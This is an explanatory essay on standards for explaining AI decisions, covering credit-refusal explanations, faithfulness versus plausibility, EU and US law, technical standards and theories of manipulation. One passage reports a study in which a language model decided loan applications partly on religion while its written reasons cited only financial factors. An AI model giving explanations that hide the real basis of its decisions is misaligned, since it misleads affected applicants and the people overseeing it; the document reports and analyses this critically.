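# Standards for explaining AI decisions: how to inform users without manipulating them

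## What explanation standards are and how explanations can mislead

An explanation standard is a legal rule or technical norm that specifies what an explanation of an AI output must contain, look like or achieve. Credit is one of the oldest fields to have such rules. For example, a bank might use an AI system to score loan applications and reject an applicant because of her low score. If she asks why, the bank could answer in several ways, and she could learn much more from some answers than from others.

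### Four answers to a refused applicant

The bank could tell her that her income lowered her score a lot, her short time in her job lowered it a little, and her repayment record raised it. This is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The common methods, SHAP and LIME, produce post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure builds after the decision instead of reading them directly off the model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) points out that such methods work in principle on any model, however complex, and that the bank can use them without disclosing the model. Each explanation describes only one decision.

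The bank could instead tell her what would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of answer, called a counterfactual explanation, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant earning £30,000 a year would have got the loan on £45,000. The general form is that the system returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned *p′* if those values had been different and all others the same. Ideally the change is the smallest that would produce the other result, but several changes may work, and Wachter and colleagues think a varied set will often help more than the single nearest one. The applicant learns how the outcome depends on facts about her, but nothing about the model's inner workings.

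Counterfactual explanations and "principal reasons" give people different information. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares the two. Principal reasons, which come from US credit law, are the factors that weighed most against an applicant, and she may be unable to change them. A search for counterfactuals usually looks for the easiest changes that would have altered the decision. A counterfactual can therefore be true and still leave her believing that she controlled the outcome, when the decision depended largely on something like race. A list of principal reasons may instead leave her with no idea what to do next.

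The bank could also send a paragraph of prose. Language models now often write these narrative explanations. Sometimes the model that made the decision also writes the reasons for it, which Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) discuss as self-explanation in *From Plausible to Actionable*. In other cases, a language model puts a feature attribution into words. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that this retelling can over-interpret the numbers, leave some out or invent causal claims, even though it starts from a calculation. They want a verification step before the explanation reaches the reader.

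Finally, the bank could write that it refused the loan "based on our criteria". This is a placebic explanation, one that has the form of an explanation but carries no information about the decision. The term goes back to the psychologist Ellen Langer, whose experiments showed that people accept an uninformative excuse when the inconvenience to them is small. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested placebic explanations on 189 people learning to choose the best age to start claiming a US state pension. During practice, a third of them got informative explanations, a third got placebic ones and a third got none. On a later test without help, the informed group made smaller errors than the placebic group, which did no better than the group with no explanations. (The informed group was also more accurate than the group with no explanations, but not significantly so, though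 it did earn significantly larger bonuses for accurate answers.) Yet participants rated the placebic explanations as satisfying as the informative ones.

US credit law does not let lenders explain a refusal only by referring to their "internal standards or policies". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out this rule in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

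Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the system did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept confusing the two, which they considered dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

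In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models decide on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, giving each model pairs of applications that differed in a single attribute. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, approved one application and rejected the other without mentioning religion in either explanation. It called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern when rejecting the applicant, but said creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when approving. A reader who saw only one of these explanations would have had little reason to object. Over the whole set, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped within a pair, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

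A gap of 3.7 points is small, and it doesn't show that written reasons are worthless. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that other models predicted a language model's behaviour better after reading its self-explanations. This held for every model in the study, and for the best ones the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Both findings can be true because an explanation can give real information about the main factors and still omit one that the applicant would very much like to know about.

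This is one reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend, and to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. Researchers have not settled on a way to measure that degree. They cannot observe a language model's decision process directly, so they use proxies, such as deleting the words an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

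A faithful explanation may, of course, describe a bad decision. That is when the applicant needs it most.

### Trust and reliance

The loan officer at the bank reads explanations too, to decide whether to follow the system. Researchers separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They usually measure trust by questionnaire, and they measure reliance by whether people follow the system's output. The 2022 paper *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI) takes the distinction from the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See, who defined trust as an attitude about whether an agent will help a person reach their goals in uncertain and vulnerable situations. People can rely on a system they distrust. For example, an officer may follow the scoring system despite distrusting it because her employer expects her to.

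Neither measure shows whether she follows the system when she should. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tried to find this out. Over-reliance is following the system when its output is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting an output that is right. The rate at which users accept correct outputs, minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones, measures how well they tell the two apart.

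An invented example shows why this last figure matters. Suppose the officer accepts 80% of the system's correct recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones, so her discrimination is 30 points. The bank then adds an explanation to every recommendation, and she accepts 95% of the correct ones and 75% of the wrong ones. Her reliance has risen, but her discrimination has dropped to 20 points, so she is worse at telling the system's mistakes from its successes. Yet if the system is right 90% of the time and each decision is a yes or no, the share of her decisions that are correct rises from 77% to 88%, because she defers more often to a system that is usually right. Raees and Papangelis likewise point out that when a system is accurate, good results can come from mere compliance. A study that reported only trust or overall accuracy would make these explanations look successful.

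### Who needs an explanation, and for what

Advised decision-makers are people who decide with the help of an AI output. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, list doctors, loan officers, judges and hiring managers as typical examples, and note that they are rarely experts in how the system works. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, rate these decision-makers' domain knowledge as high and their technical knowledge as low. Advised decision-makers need explanations that help them spot which outputs to overrule, case by case and often under time pressure.

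Affected persons are the people a decision is about, and Dhar and colleagues rate them low on both kinds of knowledge. Wachter and colleagues give them three aims: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to find out what they can do to get a different one, which is called recourse. One explanation may not serve all three. To contest a refusal, an applicant needs to know about factors that should not have counted, including those she can't change. For recourse, she needs to know about factors she can change, but even a true explanation of these may not help her. Barocas and colleagues imagine a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who is told only that her income was too low may move to a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment, and the lender may refuse her again.

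Ordinary users of platforms and chatbots mostly don't face formal decisions. They want to know why a feed shows them a post, or whether to believe an answer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says their trust depends on whether a model can reliably express the limits of its knowledge. They seem to ask for little more. In *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of the risks that chatbot users report, worries about explanation made up 1.23% of the total, and users mainly cared about explanation when the stakes were high and they had to verify something. But this is weak evidence that explanations do them no harm, since people seldom report a false explanation they believed.

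Chatbots also produce a lot of explanation-like text, even when no one asks for it. *Watching AI Think* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which explanations within a conversation increased users' understanding and trust, but also their over-reliance. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) classes such text as a dark pattern (an interface design that works against its user) when a chatbot presents it to someone who expects a real explanation.

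### What a standard can fix

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit, but the broader demand for explanations of AI decisions arose between about 2016 and 2018. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) recounts that DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched a programme on explainable AI in 2016. In the same period, lawyers began to dispute whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, enforced from 25 May 2018, gives people a right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues thought it did not, and proposed counterfactual explanations partly to avoid the dispute.

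A standard can set requirements for the content of an explanation, the method used to produce it, its format, or its measured effect on users. The US credit rule, for example, regulates some of these more closely than others.

The rule is fairly strict about content. The lender must give specific reasons, describe factors it actually considered or scored, and include every factor that was a principal reason. But it need not tell the applicant how or why a factor hurt her. For example, it can list "length of residence" without saying whether hers was too short.

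The rule does not require a single method for choosing which reasons to give. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable ways to pick them from a scoring system. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It can also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. Because the two averages differ, the reasons given for the same refusal can depend on which one the lender uses.

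Applicants receive the reasons in a written notice, normally within 30 days, and the commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help them. Lenders don't have to measure the notice's effect or show that applicants understand the reasons or can act on them.

Technical bodies have also published norms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2021), proposed four principles, including that an explanation should be understandable to its individual user and, separately, that it should correctly reflect the system's process. Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted these two qualities kept apart. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2025), issued a technical specification that describes methods for meeting the explainability objectives of different groups. In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) reviewed policy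 documents and standards from the EU, the US and the UK. They found that the policies often used coarse notions of what an explanation is, and they worried about how much discretion this leaves to whoever provides one.

A thought experiment from Jacovi and Goldberg counts against standards that specify only the effect an explanation should have on users. In it, a system highlights words in a text as the supposed basis for its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct outputs, but every highlight would be false as an account of the model. A decision-maker who uses the system for advice might reasonably accept this, but the highlights would not help an affected person contest a refusal. For explanations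 given to affected people, a test of effects therefore cannot replace a requirement that the content be faithful to the model.

### Who writes the explanation

Explaining a decision is harder when the writer and the reader of the explanation want different things. Bordt and colleagues call a context cooperative when the two want the same thing, and their clearest case is a developer debugging a model. They call a loan refusal adversarial. The applicant may use the explanation to show that the bank discriminated, and the bank knows this when it writes the explanation. It therefore has no incentive to give true insight into the system, and some incentive to make the decision look incontestable.

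Barocas and colleagues argue that a bank can mislead a loan applicant without lying, through its choice of what to leave out. It has to leave something out, because a full list of inputs would overwhelm the applicant and might reveal the model, but it can make that choice in its own favour. For example, a bank can tell an applicant what would get her a loan without mentioning that this loan carries high interest, and that a different change would have qualified her for a cheaper one. She may well take the expensive loan because she thinks it is the only one on offer.

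The conflict is sharper in some cases than in others. A bank earns money from loans, so it has reason to tell someone who just missed the threshold how to clear it, and giving false reasons can get it into legal trouble. But some of the contexts that Bordt and colleagues describe as cooperative seem less so, such as a company developing a skin cancer detection system with the doctors who will use it. The provider (the party that develops the system or places it on the market) wants correct diagnoses, but it also wants the hospital, as deployer, to keep using the product. An explanation that makes a wrong output look right doesn't hurt sales until someone notices the error. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found a language model's self-explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong.

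Readers can rarely check whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge this by reading the explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need it. Outsiders can test a model if they have access to it. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, exposed the effect of religion by repeatedly submitting the same applications with one attribute changed. A refused applicant has only her own application and the bank's letter, and has to ask the bank for anything more.

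## What current laws and technical standards require

An applicant who wants more information than the bank's refusal letter gives has to rely on her legal rights. In the European Union, these come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the new Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act. The three laws overlap, but each covers a different set of decisions and requires somewhat different information.

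### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The right mainly concerns decisions under Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Lawyers long disputed when a decision counts as solely automated and what makes information meaningful, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has now ruled on both questions.

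The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A bank had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had arrived at that score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that only its customers made decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency would not owe her one and the bank usually doesn't know how the score was calculated.

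The Court considered what the explanation must contain in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated system had rated the customer's credit as too weak. When the customer asked about the logic involved, Dun & Bradstreet disclosed little, and what it did disclose suggested that the customer's credit was good.

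The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result, so that the customer can understand which data it used and how. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court derived these requirements from the purpose of the right. Article 22 lets people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, and they can't do either effectively without knowing how the organisation reached it.

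The words "actually applied" amount to a faithfulness requirement, though the Court did not say how to test for it. The Court suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. This probably doesn't mean that a single counterfactual is always enough, because an applicant who learns only that a higher income would have got her the loan does not learn which other data the lender used. Under the same judgment, she should be able to understand that.

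Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy. The Court accepted that trade secrets can limit the right, but a company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much to disclose. Austrian law had normally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court found such a rule incompatible with the GDPR. This may be the most useful part of the ruling for a customer who suspects that an explanation is false, because someone independent can examine the details once she files a complaint or a lawsuit.

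Before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, national courts often required less detail. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that the Amsterdam court of appeal asked only for the aggregate weights of the factors across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. The Advocate General in the SCHUFA case wanted both those weights and the reasons for the individual result. The difference matters because, in Górski's example, a model may give income half the weight in general while credit history decides a particular case. Aggregate weights alone look inadequate after Dun & Bradstreet, since the Court refers there to the procedure applied to one person's data to obtain a specific result.

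### Credit decisions in Europe and the United States

The GDPR right may not cover an applicant whose loan officer genuinely weighs the score against other evidence, because the decision is then not solely automated. The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, closes much of this gap. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also give the lender her view and ask it to review the decision.

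Górski complains that the content of this right is "anything but clear". Explaining the "logic" could mean anything from telling a consumer that the bank used an AI system to giving her a set of formulas that show how the model turned her data into a result. Because the directive borrows much of its wording from the GDPR, Górski treats the GDPR as an important guide to its meaning. If courts agree, the Dun & Bradstreet judgment will shape credit explanations even where a person made the final decision.

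The American rule on credit refusals, by contrast, entitles an applicant to reasons whether the decision came from a model, a loan officer or a points table. The lender must either send her the specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. Unlike an American lender, a European one must explain how it used an applicant's data. But no European text rules out particular vague phrases, as the American rule does.

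California has moved closer to the European approach. Its privacy regulations on automated decision-making became final in September 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions such as hiring and housing. If a consumer asks, a business must explain the technology's logic so that she can understand how it processed her information to produce an output about her, though the business may leave out trade secrets. The regulations will do little for most people who apply to a bank, because California's privacy act exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law.

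### Two duties in the AI Act

The AI Act creates one duty to explain a system to the organisation that uses it, and another to explain a decision to the person it affects. Both duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including credit scoring, recruitment, school admissions, public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance.

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limits, but they must describe its capabilities for explaining its output only "where applicable". The Act therefore doesn't seem to require a system to generate explanations if deployers can interpret its output in another way.

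Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, such as the loan officer, to interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Few legal texts on explanation mention over-reliance. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics set in advance, and the tests must show compliance with Articles 13 and 14, among others. One could read this as a duty to test whether officers catch errors, but the Act does not specify such a test or set a threshold, so a provider may well choose an easier metric.

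*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) applies the Act to a real hospital system that predicts how long intensive-care patients will stay, to help coordinators decide whom to move when beds run out. It finds that the Act regulates the relationship between provider and deployer and barely addresses the needs of the clinician who reads the prediction. This is a little harsh, since Article 14 lists what the clinician must be able to do, but the article doesn't list what she needs to be shown. The 2026 amendment also softened a related duty, so that organisations must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, rather than ensure that they understand it well enough.

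Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that deployers make on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The explanations must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't have to be fully automated. The article excludes safety systems for critical infrastructure, and it doesn't cover products such as medical devices that count as high-risk only under Annex I. If a hospital's prediction system is high-risk only because it is a medical device, a patient whom coordinators move on the basis of its output has no claim under Article 86.

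### When Article 86 applies, and who enforces it

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main duties for Annex III systems, including those in Articles 13 and 14, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it does not affect Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still shows Article 86 under the general starting date, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

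People may not yet be able to use the right to an explanation in Article 86. Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions, though an applicant could argue that Annex III names credit scoring clearly enough without it. Article 111(2) is a harder obstacle. It covers systems already on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start, and applies the Act to their operators, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts private deployers of every system now in use from Article 86 until December 2027, and for longer if the design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

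A court might reject that reading. According to the preamble, the grace period is meant to give providers time and to spare unchanged products from new certification. A bank needs neither of these to explain a refusal. But for now, an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

The sanctions are uneven too. A provider that breaches Article 13 faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower). Article 86 is not on the list of provisions that carry this fine, but member states must still set penalties for any breach of the Act, and anyone can complain to the national market surveillance authority. The amendment also made an exception for systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, such as those built into very large online platforms. The Office can fine their operators for breaching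 any provision that applies to them, listed or not. By comparison, a company that violates the GDPR's right of access can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of turnover.

Whether Article 86 matters for credit is also disputed. It applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for credit scoring. This seems right for ordinary consumer loans, but the directive excludes mortgages and, in most cases, loans above €100,000. A mortgage applicant whose bank combines a score with human judgement might not be covered by either the directive or Article 22 of the GDPR, and Article 86 would then give her a right to an explanation.

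### Posts, adverts and feeds

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their posts or suspends their accounts. The statement must include the facts the service relied on, the law or contract term it applied, whether automated tools detected the content or made the decision, and how the user can seek redress. It must be as precise as reasonably possible and reasonably allow the user to make effective use of that redress.

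Under Article 26, users must be able to find out, directly from an advert, the main parameters that determined who would see it and, where applicable, how to change them. Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Users therefore get a general description of the ranking system, but Article 27 does not entitle them to an explanation of why a particular post appeared in their feed.

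The table sorts the main duties by content, form and intended effect.

| Duty | Required content | Required form | What the reader should be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Concise, intelligible, easily accessible | Understand and contest the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Logic and risks of the processing, its significance and effects | Clear and comprehensible | Not stated, but she can also give her view and request a review |
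| AI Act, Article 13 | Accuracy, limits, help with interpreting outputs | Instructions for use | Interpret the output and use it appropriately |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Role of the AI system, main elements of the decision | Clear and meaningful | Exercise her rights (preamble only) |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Facts, legal or contractual ground, use of automation | Clear, as specific as reasonably possible | Make effective use of redress |
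| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Most significant criteria, reasons for their importance | Plain language in the terms and conditions | Not stated |
| US credit rule | Specific principal reasons | Written statement | Not stated |

None of these laws prescribes a method for producing the explanation. The official commentary on the American rule comes closest, but it allows alternatives. Several of the laws state what an explanation should achieve, but only as a purpose that guides how the law is interpreted. A bank doesn't have to show that applicants understood its explanation or that any of them used it to contest a decision. No duty in the table addresses explanations that lead people to trust a system more than it deserves, though the AI Act separately bans some manipulative systems.

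### Technical standards

Standards could supply the missing detail. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has requested and published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, and that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The rest, including the work on transparency, are still in development.

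Hummel and colleagues note that the harmonised standards will add detail to Articles 9 to 15 and Article 17, which all set duties for providers. Even when the standards are finished, a bank that must give an applicant "clear and meaningful" explanations under Article 86 will have no harmonised standard that defines them. The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on a list of topics, but Article 86 is not on that list.

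Two international documents already exist, and both are voluntary. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from 2025, ranks below a full international standard and sets no pass mark.

IEEE 7001, a standard from an engineering association, is more specific. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, level 1 requires accessible documentation, and level 2 adds interactive training material. At level 3 the user can ask the system why it just did something, and at level 4 what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 requires continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs. Assessors check whether a system has the feature that a level requires, but this might not reveal that a robot answers every "why" question with a plausible falsehood. Neither document requires companies to test their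 explanations on users.

### Matching explanation methods to the law

The laws leave the method open, so companies have to guess which methods will satisfy them. Hummel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fresz and colleagues that derived requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. Fresz and colleagues concluded that each area calls for different properties and that existing methods fully satisfy none of them. The methods' main weaknesses were limited correctness and the lack of any indication of how confident one can be in an explanation.

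Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, went further and ranked ten common methods against the AI Act. They gave each method a score from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether it names only factors that truly influenced the output and whether similar cases get similar explanations. A legal expert among them judged which properties each article requires. For Article 86, the overall score is the average of three parts:

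*S* = (*F* + *R* + *C*) / 3

*F* is faithfulness, *R* is robustness, and *C* is complexity, where scores are higher for explanations that use fewer features. Each has a maximum of 1. Within *R*, stability has full weight and resistance to deliberate manipulation has half weight, because the researchers read the Act as only partly requiring such resistance.

SHAP, a feature attribution method, ranks first with an overall score of 0.80, based on 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity. Anchors, a method that states short if-then rules, ranks second with 0.68. SHAP also ranks first for Articles 13 and 14 and for the technical documentation that providers must prepare.

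This is a useful way to get lawyers and engineers to talk about the same properties, but the ranking is fragile. ChatGPT drafted the property scores, and the researchers revised every one after reading the literature. They say that the results do not prove compliance. The order did not change when they shifted the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this check did not vary the property scores, which matter more.

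The counterfactual method DiCE scores 0.8 for faithfulness, 0.4 for robustness and 0.8 for complexity, or 0.67 overall. Its robustness score is low because Sovrano and colleagues gave it 1 out of 5 for stability, saying that its answers change from one run to the next. With a 4 for stability, the same mark as SHAP, DiCE would tie for first place at 0.80. A bank could stop the variation between runs by fixing the method's random starting point, although similar applicants might still get quite different answers. Since the Court of Justice has hinted that counterfactual information may suffice under the GDPR, this ranking isn't a good reason for a company to avoid DiCE.

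A more serious limitation is that the formula doesn't measure whether readers understand the explanation. It uses the number of features as a proxy for clarity, but a short list of numbers can confuse people as easily as a long one. SHAP's top score for faithfulness applies only to exact calculations, and companies often use faster approximations.

### Justification in place of explanation

Górski thinks this whole approach is mistaken from the start. Philosophers of science distinguish between how someone arrived at a conclusion and how they justify it. Judges, for instance, may reach a verdict partly through intuition or bias, but they give the parties reasons based on law and evidence, and nobody expects a record of their brain activity. In Górski's view, technical explanation methods offer consumers something like that record, when consumers should get a justification that connects the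 decision to legal and social norms and to their own situation. Otherwise the right to explanation becomes a "regulatory fiction", in which the bank complies on paper and the applicant learns nothing she can use.

Górski has some evidence for the complaint. In earlier studies that he co-wrote, lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of methods such as SHAP and LIME. They were used to facts and chains of argument, but the methods gave them passages with the influential words marked. Tax lawyers also found such explanations very different from what they normally worked with. If lawyers struggle, loan applicants probably will too. These findings are a reason for banks to rewrite the raw output in plain language before showing it to people, but they don't show that the underlying information is useless.

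Society tolerates a gap between a judge's thinking and the written reasons because a higher court can review those reasons against the law and the case file. But a loan applicant has no case file to check the bank's justification against, and her interests conflict with the bank's. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, the financial reasons that left out the applicant's religion might well have passed as a justification.

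A bank also couldn't safely offer only a justification. The Court of Justice asks for the procedure and principles "actually applied", and American lenders must name factors they actually considered. Górski doesn't really dispute this, despite the paper's title. He finally defends a broad reading, in which the applicant is entitled to both a technical explanation and a legal justification. This reading is stronger than the title's slogan because the applicant could compare the two. If the bank can't justify the factor that counted most against her, she has grounds for a complaint.

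## When an explanation counts as manipulation

A bank can mislead an applicant without saying anything false by leaving out one of the reasons for its decision. Suppose its model refuses her a loan partly because of her income and partly because of her postcode. She would have got the loan if she had earned £4,000 more a year or lived two streets away. The bank's letter mentions only the £4,000. She concludes that her pay was the problem, starts looking for a better-paid job and never asks why her address counted against her.

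If the decision was fully automated, the letter probably falls short of what the Court of Justice requires, but that doesn't settle whether it also manipulates her. A standard that forbids manipulation needs a test for it, and the available tests give different results for this letter.

### Can honest disclosure manipulate?

Wang (2022), in *Transparency as Manipulation?*, argues that disclosing how an algorithm works can manipulate the people it affects. His example is the FICO credit score, which over 90% of American lenders use. Anyone can look up what kinds of data go into the score, where the data come from and which data points count. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, reconstructs Wang's argument. Consumers learn from the disclosure that paying bills on time raises their score, and they adapt because they benefit from a good score. Gradually they come to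 see the criteria as "natural and necessary", partly because the algorithm seems scientific, and they stop considering that it might be arbitrary or unfair. Lenders end up with borrowers who pay interest and seldom default. Wang concludes that when operators have far more power than the public, this process is manipulation because it exploits people's weaknesses for the operators' benefit.

On this account, the bank manipulates the applicant if its letter teaches her that a responsible borrower is simply someone who earns £4,000 more than she does. But a complete letter, with the postcode included, could have the same effect, perhaps a stronger one, because it would look more scientific. So the account gives little help in telling good explanations from bad ones. Wang might not mind, because he concludes that opening the black box is not enough unless the power relations behind it also change.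 Pamuk makes a related argument about governments in *Beyond Transparency*: counterfactual explanations and transparency are both supposed to empower individuals, but they make them dependent in new ways.

Ulrik Franke replied that one can accept all of Wang's facts without concluding that anything bad has happened, since the norms may be good. He borrowed a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who called an act "in equilibrium" if the person would want to do it just as much after learning what caused her to want it. For example, someone who pays her card bill on time for the sake of her score may still want to after learning that lenders designed the score to protect their own money. But if she buys on credit because she read that extra debt won't hurt her score, she may change her mind when she learns how much lenders earn from the interest. People will react differently to such facts,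 so Franke thought they could reasonably disagree about how much to care.

In his 2023 answer, Wang calls this a political matter that goes beyond individual choice. He says nobody has to reflect on every purchase, but a democracy needs people who can reflect on such systems when they want to. He adds that slavery was wrong even if some slaves felt happy. This comparison assumes that publishing credit criteria wrongs someone, which is the point in dispute. Wang is more persuasive when he warns that companies can use selective openness to soothe the public and regulators.

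Franke's test may be more useful for a standard than he intended, because it can be applied without knowing what the bank was thinking. A researcher could tell the applicant about the postcode and the bank's decision to leave it out of the explanation, then see whether she still accepts the refusal. If she now wants to complain, the omission was steering her. But Franke offered the test as a guide to how much people should care, not as a definition of manipulation, and her reaction will depend partly on how the researcher tells her.

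### Indifference to reasons

Klenk agrees with Wang that disclosure can be manipulative, but disagrees about why. Wang took the idea of exploited vulnerabilities from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who consider exploiting vulnerabilities a common means of manipulation but require only that the influence is hidden. A manager who openly threatens an employee's career exploits a vulnerability but, on their view, does not manipulate the employee. Klenk also doubts that a tendency to follow norms is a vulnerability, since everyone has it and it is often useful.

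He also argues, less convincingly, that disclosure doesn't make an unfair system any worse, because the system was already unfair and secrecy would hardly be better. But the bank was going to send a letter anyway, so its letter should be compared with one that mentions the postcode, not with silence. By that comparison, the applicant has lost a ground for complaint.

Klenk's own proposal, the indifference view, is that manipulation is influence that aims to be effective but whose form is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. For example, a politician manipulates voters by choosing a picture of foreign-looking people because it will stir up hatred, and not because it shows anyone a reason to vote. On this view, whether an explanation is manipulative depends on why someone chose that method. A company that explains its algorithm in a video is manipulating users if it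 chose video to win their favour, but not if it chose video because people learn well that way.

The same letter from the bank could therefore be manipulative or not, depending on why staff mentioned only the income. If they thought it was the most useful thing for an applicant to know, the letter is not manipulative, even though it misleads her. It is manipulative if they did so because letters about postcodes attract complaints, even if she finds a better job and is happy about it. Klenk accepts such results and compares them to deception, where a deceiver may cause a true belief by accident.

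Klenk lists the wish to satisfy a regulator among potentially manipulative motives. Many banks explain refusals only because they have to, but they can still choose their wording for the reader's benefit, so a legal requirement to explain doesn't necessarily make the explanations manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*, also allows that manipulation can be permissible, for instance when a company explains its algorithm for the wrong reasons but informs people well. That seems sensible, but it means that someone who has shown a letter to be manipulative still needs a further argument for banning it.

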